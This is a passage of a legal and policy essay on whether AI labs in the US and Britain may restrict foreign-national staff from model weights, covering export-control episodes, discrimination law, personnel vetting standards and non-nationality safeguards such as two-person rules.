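On 30 June he withdrew the rest. He said in a statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that the department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and that companies no longer needed a licence for deemed exports of either one. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The models had been offline for 18 days.

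Anthropic's foreign engineers regained access to Mythos 5 before most American companies did. The department may have needed them to help fix the problem, but officials who saw foreign staff as the main danger would probably not have restored their access so early. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the government had found a threat from these employees. It does show that the government can cut them off from their work in an evening, and Just Security warns that any lab could receive a similar letter about its next model.

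### Proposals to bar foreign staff from every lab

Some officials had reportedly wanted to bar foreign staff directly, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order on AI. The letter to Anthropic made other companies worry about such limits again. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that weekend that the company had argued forcefully against them, according to a summary in The State of AI.

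No draft of the proposal appears to be public, so it is unclear whether it would have exempted green-card holders or citizens of allied countries. The table shows which of three people each measure would restrict if it applied at a frontier lab.

| Measure | Jun: Chinese citizen, work visa | Alfozan: Saudi citizen, green card | Mei: US citizen, parents in Shanghai | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
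| Ban sought in the Cotton letter | Yes | No | No | Not adopted |
| House GATE Act | Yes | No | No | Not passed |
| Deemed-export rule | Yes, for controlled technology | No | No | In force |
| June order | Yes | No | No | Withdrawn |
| Hiring only US citizens | Yes | Yes | No | Advocated by some investors and executives |

All five restrictions would apply to Jun, even though China has little leverage over him while his family is in Canada, and none would apply to Mei, whom China could pressure most easily. Only the strictest would have stopped Alfozan, and it would also exclude every British, Canadian and Indian engineer who has not become a US citizen.

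In March 2026 the Pentagon raised a concern broader than citizenship. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was among the worries behind the department's dispute with the company, according to extracts on Slashdot. The main public dispute was over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, so his statement may reflect the Pentagon's position in the lawsuit as much as concern about staff. "Ties to China" could describe Mei, Daniel or almost any AI researcher with a Chinese co-author.

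Michael is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump set up to decide how the government should handle the most advanced AI. It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October 2026, two days after the US Department of Justice announced Alfozan's arrest. By then, OpenAI staff were discussing whether the case would bring pressure to stop hiring foreigners. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and assigned Michael to build a system for labs to report hacks, breaches and jailbreaks.

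The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to decide on its approach. It could still recommend limits on foreign staff, but it had announced none by early December. Meanwhile, the labs have been strengthening their own defences. Constantin (2026) reported in late November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence agencies.

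### Screening by nationality in Britain

Britain already uses nationality to decide which researchers to check. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which began in 2007, many foreign postgraduates need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa to study subjects with possible military uses. These include parts of computer science and AI. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and a few other countries are exempt. In 2021 the government extended the scheme from students to researchers.

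A Chinese applicant must describe her background and planned research, and officials then decide her case. Most applicants succeed, but the Guardian reported in 2023 that the Foreign Office had turned down 1,104 scientists and postgraduate students in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Part of the increase must come from the scheme's expansion during those years to cover researchers and more military technologies. The Foreign Office doesn't normally give detailed reasons for a refusal, so outsiders can't tell how many of those people posed a real risk.

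ATAS is fairer than a ban because a Chinese citizen can pass it. But it still exempts Americans and Canadians, even though they too might have parents in Shanghai. British citizens and people with settled status are also exempt. ATAS checks people only when they apply, so it would not detect an officer's visit to someone's family two years later.

The scheme applies to company researchers only in limited cases. For a skilled worker, the requirement depends on the job's occupation code and whether the work involves doctoral-level research in a listed subject, so it can in principle apply to jobs at a private lab. A software engineer may fall outside it. The Global Talent visa, which suits prominent AI researchers, doesn't require a certificate.

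British export law has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. It mainly controls technology that leaves the country, and covers transfers inside Britain only in narrow cases, chiefly where the sender knows that someone will use the technology abroad for weapons of mass destruction. A London lab can therefore usually let a Chinese citizen work on its most capable model without an export licence, as long as the work and the weights stay in Britain. If she opens the model's files on her laptop while visiting China, the lab may need a licence.

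## May an employer treat staff differently by nationality?

If export law allows a lab to assign a Chinese citizen to its best model, employment law may bar the lab from excluding her because of her nationality. American law covers discrimination by birthplace and by citizenship in separate statutes, while British law treats both as race discrimination.

### Birthplace and passport in American law

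Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2) forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers hiring, firing, pay and working conditions, as well as classifying staff in ways that limit their opportunities. An engineer who loses access to a model's weights because of her national origin could therefore sue even if her salary stays the same. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee who challenges a transfer need only show some harm, even if it is not serious.

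The US Supreme Court distinguished national origin from citizenship in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co., Inc.* (1973). Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas, applied to work as a seamstress in San Antonio, and Farah rejected her because it hired only US citizens. The Court sided with the company, with one justice dissenting. It held that national origin means the country where a person was born or from which her ancestors came. Farah plainly did not object to Mexican origin, since people of Mexican ancestry made up more than 96 percent of its San Antonio staff.

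Farah's rule applied to foreigners of every nationality, so the decision may not cover an employer that bars only Chinese citizens. The Court added that a company could not refuse foreigners of Mexican ancestry while hiring those of Anglo-Saxon background. It also said that a citizenship rule breaks the law if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has a similar rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller (2022). A lab that lets British and Indian citizens handle the weights but not Chinese citizens looks more like the Court's forbidden example than like Farah.

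The lab could answer that its rule depends on citizenship alone, since a Canadian citizen born in Shanghai would keep her access. A 1991 case gives this argument some support. A federal appeals court let the electronics firm Quasar favour Japanese citizens among its executives, although a treaty with Japan also protected that preference. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a rule against citizens of one named country is based on citizenship or national origin.

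### Two statutes that do cover citizenship

The Immigration and Nationality Act (U.S. Code, *§ 1324b*, 2020) forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status when hiring or firing. This ban protects only US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and some permanent residents, so someone on an ordinary work visa has no claim under it.

A permanent resident loses the protection if she does not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, usually about five years after she gets her green card. China does not recognise dual nationality, so an engineer who keeps her Chinese passport to visit her parents easily may lose her protection under the Act.

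Taking an employee off a project is neither hiring nor firing, so the Act may not cover it. A judge can lift restrictions on an employee's assignments as a remedy under the Act, but the Act doesn't define when such restrictions are unlawful. The Act also lets an employer prefer a US citizen over a foreigner if the two are equally qualified.

A much older statute, usually called section 1981, is a bigger obstacle for a lab. It gives everyone in the country "the same right" as "white citizens" to make and enforce contracts, including employment contracts. In *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998), a Jamaican citizen had lost his post in a carpenters' union because he was not an American. The Second Circuit appeals court held that section 1981 forbids private organisations to discriminate against foreigners. Congress enacted the relevant wording as part of an 1870 voting-rights law, chiefly to protect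 Chinese immigrants in California from hostile state laws.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, has since gone further in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). A naturalised American alleged that Meta had passed him over for visa holders whom it could pay less. Two of the three judges held that section 1981 also protects citizens from discrimination, because "the same" right cannot be a lesser or a greater one. Meta did not dispute that the statute protects noncitizens. A lab in San Francisco would therefore struggle to argue that it may treat a Chinese engineer worse than an American because of her citizenship.

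The law is less clear in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit ruled in 1987 that section 1981's protection for foreigners binds only governments. Congress amended the section in 1991 to cover "nongovernmental discrimination". The Second Circuit read the amendment as barring private discrimination against foreigners too, but other courts need not follow that reading.

### When security is a defence

Title VII's national security exception applies only when the job, or access to the place where people do it, is subject to a security requirement under a federal statute or presidential order, and the person does not meet that requirement. A lab's own worries about espionage are not enough. This usually means a job that needs a security clearance. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected a discrimination claim by Wagih Makky, an Egyptian-born American who had lost his clearance at the Transportation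 Security Administration, partly over his foreign relatives. The court held that he was not qualified for the job without the clearance.

The national security exception refers to refusing to hire someone or discharging them. The EEOC's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *The national security exception*, refers more broadly to denying "employment opportunities", so a lab might argue that it also covers reassignment. Under either wording, the exception applies only if there is a government requirement. Just Security reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum told agencies to help willing AI companies vet their staff. That offer of help is probably not a requirement.

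Title VII also allows an employer to use national origin where it is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning something the business reasonably needs to operate. A lab could claim that it cannot safely employ people born in China to work on model weights. That argument is weak while other labs employ them to do this work, and no court appears to have accepted it.

The Immigration and Nationality Act permits citizenship discrimination when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. If a lab's Pentagon contract restricts certain jobs to Americans, the lab can apply that restriction to those jobs, but not to the rest of the company. Where the deemed-export rule requires a licence to show technology to a foreign employee, the lab can withhold that technology from the employee until it has the licence. Section 1981 has no such exception in its text, though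 a court would almost certainly accept that an employer must obey a valid federal export rule.

The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic presumably gave the company this defence while the order was in force. But Mayer Brown doubts that the department had the authority to treat remote use of a model as an export, because the department had published three opinions to the contrary between 2009 and 2014. If a court struck down a similar order, foreign employees might ask whether the law had ever required their exclusion. In August, Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter asking the administration what legal authority it would use to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

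### Employers who read too much into export law

General Motors paid $365,000 in civil penalties in April 2023 to settle a case about its export checks. The Justice Department had found that, until at least September 2021, the company required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. Export law treats permanent residents like citizens, so General Motors did not need to know which foreign passport they held. It had also merged its export check with the check every US employer must make that a new worker is allowed to work, so it demanded particular documents from foreigners who had a legal right to choose which ones to show. The settlement required General Motors to separate the two checks, train its staff and accept monitoring.

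The Justice Department published guidance for other employers at the same time. The current version, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), points out that the export regulations "don't contain employment or hiring requirements". They restrict what a company may release to certain people. The department advises employers to check only people whose jobs involve controlled items, to explain why they are asking, and to file the answers separately from work-permission records.

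Other employers advertised jobs for US citizens only or excluded Americans with a second nationality, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ enforcement of US export controls compliance in context of anti-discrimination laws* (2024). The Justice Department also sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that the company had wrongly cited export law as a reason not to hire refugees and people granted asylum. The Trump administration dropped the case in February 2025, before any ruling on that allegation.

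Federal enforcement now focuses on employers who disfavour Americans. Mayer Brown (2026) describes EEOC guidance and enforcement against "anti-American" bias, and Ogletree reports that a New Jersey staffing firm paid $313,420 over job advertisements that allegedly discriminated against US citizens. A lab that excluded Chinese citizens might therefore face little risk of federal enforcement at present. But the statutes have not changed, and employees can bring their own claims under all three.

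### What British law forbids

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, defines race to include nationality as well as colour and ethnic or national origins. Espinoza's case would have been much stronger under this Act. If a London lab treats someone worse because she is a Chinese citizen, that is direct race discrimination, and a good business reason is no defence. The treatment is lawful only if one of the Act's specific exceptions applies.

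The most relevant exception is section 192, which permits an employer to do what is proportionate "for the purpose of safeguarding national security". Unlike the American exception, it does not depend on a government requirement, so a private lab can invoke it itself. But the lab would have to persuade an employment tribunal that it was protecting national security and not just its own trade secrets. It would also have to explain why a milder measure would not have been enough, which is hard if it could have prevented all staff from copying the weights instead. No tribunal appears to have ruled on such a restriction at an AI company.

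Britain's Home Office suspended Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, in 2006 after police arrested his brother and cousin over a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. Police released the brother without charge, and nobody suspected Tariq of involvement. The Home Office still withdrew his security clearance because it feared that people might press him to abuse his position. Tariq claimed race and religious discrimination. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that the tribunal could consider secret evidence that he and his own lawyers would not see, but it did not rule on whether the Home Office had discriminated against him.

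An employer may also discriminate by nationality to comply with British legislation or a condition set by a minister, but American export law does not qualify. US rules can also require a licence before an American lab's London office shows controlled American technology to a Chinese employee. If the office excludes her to comply with those rules, she could bring a claim in London, and the lab would probably have to rely on section 192. Anthropic avoided this conflict in June by switching off both models for everyone.

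In *Taiwo v Olaigbe* (2016), two Nigerian domestic workers sued employers who had exploited their insecure immigration status. The Supreme Court held that mistreating someone because of that status is not direct discrimination by nationality, since many foreigners in Britain have secure status. A rule against temporary visa holders could still be indirect discrimination, which means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a rule if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, which can include protecting trade secrets.

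A London lab could therefore give access to the weights only to the few people who need it, monitor all of them, and ask them all the same questions about outside payments and foreign contacts. It could also apply a nationality condition that a minister had imposed for particular government work. It could not advertise ordinary research jobs for British citizens only, or question only its Chinese staff about their families, unless one of the Act's exceptions applied.

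### Three engineers in two cities

Suppose a company with labs in San Francisco and London wants to deny three of its engineers access to its model weights. Jun is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Lan, also a Chinese citizen, has permanent residence. Mei was born in Shanghai and is now a citizen of the country where she works. No government contract covers their jobs, and no export rule requires a licence.

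| Engineer | San Francisco | London | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun | Probably unlawful under section 1981 | Unlawful unless section 192 applies | Whether a rule against Chinese citizens also breaks Title VII |
| Lan | Probably unlawful under section 1981 | Unlawful unless section 192 applies | The same question, and whether the Immigration and Nationality Act covers reassignment |
| Mei | Unlawful under Title VII | Unlawful unless section 192 applies | Whether fear of foreign pressure could ever make birthplace a job qualification |

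Jun has the least protection in San Francisco, because the Immigration and Nationality Act does not protect visa holders from citizenship discrimination. If the company's rule excluded "visa holders" instead of Chinese citizens, it could also break California's rules. Those rules, according to the National Law Review, forbid discrimination by immigration status unless the employer shows by clear and convincing evidence that federal immigration law requires it.

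His position would change if the Commerce Department required a licence for the weights. The company would then have to keep him away from them, but only until it got one. If the company applied for licences for its Indian staff but never for its Chinese staff, it would be choosing to treat them differently, and no court appears to have decided whether export law excuses that choice.

The deemed-export rule would not give the company a reason to exclude Lan, because it treats her like an American. If the company fired her or refused to hire her because she is not a citizen, she could also sue under the Immigration and Nationality Act, provided she had applied for citizenship in time. In London, the Equality Act protects her and Jun equally from discrimination by nationality, so her right to settle permanently makes no difference to her claim.

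Mei's case is the clearest in San Francisco. She is American, so the company can object only to her birthplace or ancestry, both of which Title VII covers as national origin. Section 1981 would probably protect her too, since courts treat ancestry discrimination as racial. If her job required a federal clearance and the government refused her one, the company could lawfully remove her from the job.

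The company might say that its concern is Mei's parents in Shanghai. If it restricted everyone with close relatives in China, Mei could still argue in San Francisco that the rule mainly affects people of Chinese origin. Under Title VII, the company would have to show that the rule was related to the job and necessary for the business, and even then Mei could win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the company had refused to adopt. A London tribunal would ask whether the rule was proportionate. In both cities the company would have a better defence if it also applied the rule to Daniel, the engineer from Ohio whose in-laws live in Chengdu.

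## Can vetting find those at risk without relying on nationality?

A company that wants to treat Mei and Daniel alike has to assess them by what each can access inside the lab and who outside it could pressure them, rather than by nationality. In July 2026, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel published a detailed plan for doing this in the Just Security article that sorts lab staff into three groups by access. They want AI labs to copy defence contractors and chipmakers, which have employed foreign engineers under export controls for decades.

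### A control plan for an AI lab

Those companies use technology control plans, which are written rules on who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

A lab would have to rethink the information-security part. A jet-engine maker can log who opened which drawing, but an unreleased model can produce controlled information that was never stored in a file. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore have the lab log what employees type into internal models and how the models respond. The logs would deter misuse and help the lab work out what happened if it had to report a violation.

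The lab would screen staff with more access more closely. For most employees, it would record whether they are foreign persons and compare their names with government lists of restricted people and organisations. Staff who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber tests would also answer questions about foreign contacts. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, meaning repeated checks of criminal, financial and other records between formal reviews.

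Under the plan, labs would still ask about nationality because the deemed-export rule requires it. Khawam and Schnabel want all other decisions to be based on a person's contacts and conduct. They take their vetting questions from existing government rules, which are harsher than their summary suggests.

### The test for "substantive contacts"

The contact questions come from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting weapons and weapons data. The section, published in the eCFR as *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, applies to foreign organisations that lawfully hold such data. A British defence firm, for example, may share it with an employee from a third country if either the British government has cleared her or the firm has screened her for "substantive contacts"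 with restricted countries and had her sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Substantive contacts include regular travel to such a country, a home or salary there, business relationships, continued allegiance, and recent or continuing contact with its agents or nationals. The firm must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request.

Khawam and Schnabel correctly report that nationality alone does not bar anyone under this section. But the section's same sentence also makes substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, grounds for presuming that an employee is a risk, unless the State Department decides otherwise. Read literally, this would cover Mei's phone calls to her parents. It would also cover Jun's dinners with his family in Vancouver if they still have Chinese passports, even though China has little leverage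 over him.

The section also relies on nationality when it lets employers skip the contact questions for staff whose only nationalities are those of NATO or EU members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. The contact test is for employers whose domestic laws prevent them from using that exception. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) introduced the test after allies objected on privacy and human-rights grounds to American demands for employees' countries of birth. A London lab has the same legal problem, so the test is a natural model for it. An American lab can borrow the questions, but the section gives it no exemption for its staff in the United States.

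### What clearance investigators weigh

For the most sensitive jobs, Khawam and Schnabel would adapt the US security clearance criteria in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4. Officials consider 13 subjects, including allegiance, money, drugs, outside activities and foreign influence, then make what SEAD-4 calls an overall common-sense judgment about the whole person.

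The guideline on foreign influence comes closer to the real danger than the ITAR test does. Contact with a relative abroad counts against someone only if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation, inducement, pressure or coercion. Officials consider which country the relative lives in and what he does there. They can also give credit for deep and longstanding ties to the United States. By these criteria, Jun's family in Vancouver should matter very little, while Mei's parents in Shanghai should matter a great deal.

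The criteria are still strict in practice, because officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00962* (Harvey, 2026), an administrative judge denied a clearance in June 2026 to a 58-year-old electrical engineer at a defence contractor. He was born in Uzbekistan, studied in Russia, lived in Israel for 16 years and became an American citizen in 2020. His parents and sister live in Israel, and his wife's parents live in Russia, where he had last been in 2007. The government based all its allegations on his foreign ties and did not accuse him of mishandling information. Its lawyer said that a heightened risk "is not a high standard to meet".

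A lab that adopted all of SEAD-4 would probably exclude most people with close family in China. It could instead ask SEAD-4's questions without adopting the rule that any doubt counts against the applicant. That rule is workable for the government because it chooses among citizens, few of whom have parents in a hostile state. But a lab recruits from a field in which a large share of the best people have parents there.

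### Five levels of sensitivity

The third model was written for AI labs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lab could withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that drew on security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. Their March 2026 draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access to custody of the model weights.

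| Level | Screening | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Background questionnaire, periodic criminal checks | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | Questionnaire, closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also giving notice of travel, and two-person approval of critical operations |
| 5 | The same, with the most intensive monitoring | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

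Labs would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Even a recruiter at level 1 would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's long clearance questionnaire. Khawam and Schnabel would exempt her, and they seem right, because the lab would otherwise collect private details about someone with no access to anything a spy wants. Anyone who stole the completed forms would also learn which employees have vulnerable relatives.

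The draft does not solve the hardest problem, which the SL5 Task Force lists among its *Open Questions*: how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard. An engineer who moved from China to California at 24 has few American records from before then. The lab could ask the police in her home town for her earlier records, but that would tell the Chinese authorities where she works and that she is about to get sensitive access.

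### What a private employer cannot find out

A lab that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate in California must tell her in writing what the inquiry covers and get her written permission. She can also ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment of herself. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress could override the state's procedures for a small set of sensitive AI jobs.

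Lyons has a point about reports that would reveal a source or warn a real agent. But private investigators mostly find public records and former employers' opinions, and the candidate is often the best person to spot a mistake. An investigator who confused the Yao Shunyu at Google DeepMind with his namesake could report that he works for Tencent, and probably only Yao would notice. A lab can also avoid much of the problem by questioning candidates itself, since these rules mainly cover outside reports.

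Labs' lack of intelligence data is a more serious obstacle. A lab can learn that an engineer visits Nanjing every year, but not that the man she has dinner with there works for the Ministry of State Security. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say that labs may need the government's help. In a later version of the standard, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* says that a formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance but might need new legislation. It offers the five-level system as an alternative for labs that have to vet staff without the government.

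### What the government has offered

President Trump offered that help a week before the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence leaders 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. "Assisting with personnel vetting" is one of six things these partnerships "may include", along with sharing threat intelligence and protecting data centres. Help with vetting is therefore optional for both the agencies and the labs.

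Khawam and Schnabel imagine the government keeping its secret information and sending the lab only a recommendation about access. This would avoid the disclosure problem in California and might catch the man in Nanjing. But an engineer could not answer evidence that neither she nor her employer had seen, so a confusion like the one between the two Yaos could end a career.

The 120 days ran out in early October, and there is no public sign that the government has vetted any lab's staff under the memorandum. In August, Defense One (2026) quoted a National Security Agency (NSA) official, Kosiba, as saying there were "a lot of conversations" among the leading AI companies, but he was talking about what their models can do. On 8 December the NSA announced that it was working with AI companies to defend them against spies "actively targeting" their technology and people, according to The Straits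 Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026). The agency was apparently responding to reports that it had pressed labs to pause research on cryptography. Neither the reported parts of its statement nor the page for NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the unit responsible for industry partnerships, mentions vetting.

The agencies may have done more in private. The memorandum has a classified annex, and labs and agencies would have little reason to disclose that they were checking employees against intelligence files.

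### Vetting and residence in Britain

Britain's national security vetting relies more openly on how long someone has lived in the country. Applicants are usually expected to have about three years' residence for a Counter-Terrorist Check, five for Security Check clearance and ten for Developed Vetting, the most searching of the three. Officials require this because they need records to examine, but they can make exceptions. Some government posts are open only to British citizens.

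Residence rules and nationality rules exclude different people. A Chinese citizen who came to London as a student 11 years ago could satisfy even the longest residence requirement, while a British engineer who has just spent six years at Stanford could fall short of the five-year one. Long residence makes someone easier to investigate, but it doesn't make relatives in the home country any safer, so vetting officers ask about them too.

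The system also isn't available to a lab that only wants to protect its own weights. An individual can't apply for clearance, and a company can generally sponsor someone only for government work that requires it. For other staff, a London lab has to rely on references, public records and its own questions, much like a lab in San Francisco.

### Two people among two thousand

Even a very good check would mostly flag people who are under no pressure. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees and a foreign state is pressing two of them. The lab's check catches 90 percent of people under pressure and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. All these numbers are invented, and the 90 percent is generous, since nobody appears to have tested such a check on people known to be under threat. On average, the results would be:

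| | Under pressure | Not under pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 99.9 | 101.7 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 1,898.1 | 1,898.3 |
| Total | 2 | 1,998 | 2,000 |

The check flags about 102 people, of whom about two are under pressure. Without other information, a flagged person is about 98 percent likely not to be under pressure. If the lab dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 100 employees who were not under pressure, and there would still be a nearly one in five chance that the check had missed at least one of the two who were.

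If a second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would cut the 102 people flagged to six or seven, and about one in four of those would be under pressure. The improvement would be smaller if both checks looked at relatives in China, because they would tend to flag the same harmless people.

Checking fewer people helps more. Suppose 40 employees can move the weights, and one of the two people under pressure is among them because a spy would target staff with that access. The check would then flag about three of the 40, and nearly one in three of those flagged would be under pressure. This is the best argument for scaling checks to access, and it doesn't depend on anyone's nationality.

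A flag is a good reason to talk privately with the employee and check her recent download logs. Until someone has done both, the lab could require a second person to approve any copying she does, while she keeps her job, pay and most of her work. The lab would be reckless to treat the flag as a finding, and it would be unfair to count it against her when she is next considered for promotion if a reviewer has cleared her.

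### The objection that contacts stand in for ancestry

Critics of profiling can fairly say that a list of employees with foreign contacts is often a list of immigrants. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 employees have close relatives in a state with a cooperation-duty law, and that all of the roughly 100 false alarms fall on them. About a third of that group would be wrongly flagged, and no other employees would be. Even if the lab had never asked about ancestry, its Chinese staff would have good reason to feel that they were being screened for it.

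Employers could reduce this problem by asking every employee whether anyone has shown unusual interest in their work, offered them undeclared money or threatened someone they care about. They would learn more from the answers than from hearing that a woman born in Wuhan phones her mother, which reveals almost nothing. Daniel should get the same questions as Mei, partly for the legal reasons that apply to any rule about relatives and partly because his wife's family lives in Chengdu.

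A lab could also apply Fang and Li's outcome test to its own flags by checking whether reviewers clear flagged staff with Chinese relatives more often than other flagged staff. Reviewers would clear nearly everyone in both groups, so one lab would have too few real cases to learn much, but several labs could pool their results.

### The objection that vetting comes too soon

Supporters of exclusion object that vetting covers only what has already happened. An engineer can pass every interview in March, then get a call in April from her father in Shanghai, frightened by a visit from the police. Under the draft SL5 standard, a weight custodian might not face another full screening for 13 months. Continuous vetting would reveal a new debt or an arrest in California, but not the police visit in Shanghai.

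Faster checks don't fix this. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports that the American agency responsible for most clearances is using AI to speed them up. A lab with similar tools could check its staff every week, but it would search the same records, which would not include the father's phone call.

People can also lie. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. An engineer who is already helping a foreign intelligence service is very unlikely to disclose it on a form, and one who is frightened for her father may not disclose that fear either.

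This objection is sound, but it doesn't justify a passport rule, which would leave Mei with full access. An employer that can't know who will come under pressure needs protections that work without that knowledge.

### Making one person's access worth less

The most useful protection is to let no one move the weights alone. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, and two authorised people to be present in the rooms that hold them. In the invented lab, if the system chose the second person at random from all the staff, either of the two pressed employees would have a 1 in 1,999 chance of being paired with the other. The protection would be weaker in a real lab, which would choose from a much smaller team and where busy colleagues tend to approve each other's requests without reading them.

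The two-person rule can also protect the engineer. If an officer demands the weights, she can truthfully say that she can't get them by herself. He may not believe her, which is a good reason for labs to publish the rule, though not how they enforce it. He would then have less reason to visit her parents in the first place.

The draft standard also limits how fast data can physically leave the machines that hold the weights. In an invented example, copying a one-terabyte model over a connection of one megabit a second would take about 93 days, which gives the lab a long time to notice. The task force has not yet settled on a limit. Neither this limit nor the two-person rule stops an engineer from describing a training method over the phone, so to protect know-how, the lab depends much more on her willingness to ask for help.

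### A safe way to report an approach

An engineer whose parents have been visited by the police needs to know what will happen to her if she reports it. A lab could promise in writing that an employee who promptly reports an approach will not lose her job or pay because of it. It could also name a security officer outside her management chain to take the report, and pay for a lawyer who represents her rather than the company. SEAD-4 similarly requires officials to consider whether someone voluntarily reported a problem and sought help with it.

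The lab may still need to take her off the most sensitive work for a while. If colleagues know that this happens only to people under suspicion, they will keep quiet about being approached themselves. Such a move would be less conspicuous if everyone with access to weights regularly rotated through less sensitive projects.

An employer can't provide everything she needs. A visa holder may reasonably fear that if she calls the FBI, it will investigate her, especially if she remembers the China Initiative. The US government could promise that reporting foreign pressure won't count against her immigration status. Victims of certain crimes, including extortion, can apply for a special visa, but Congress capped it at 10,000 a year and applicants wait for years. Nobody in California can protect her parents in China. A lab can offer to help them emigrate if they want to and China lets them leave.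 If they stay, it can keep her report confidential so that the officer doesn't find out she made one.
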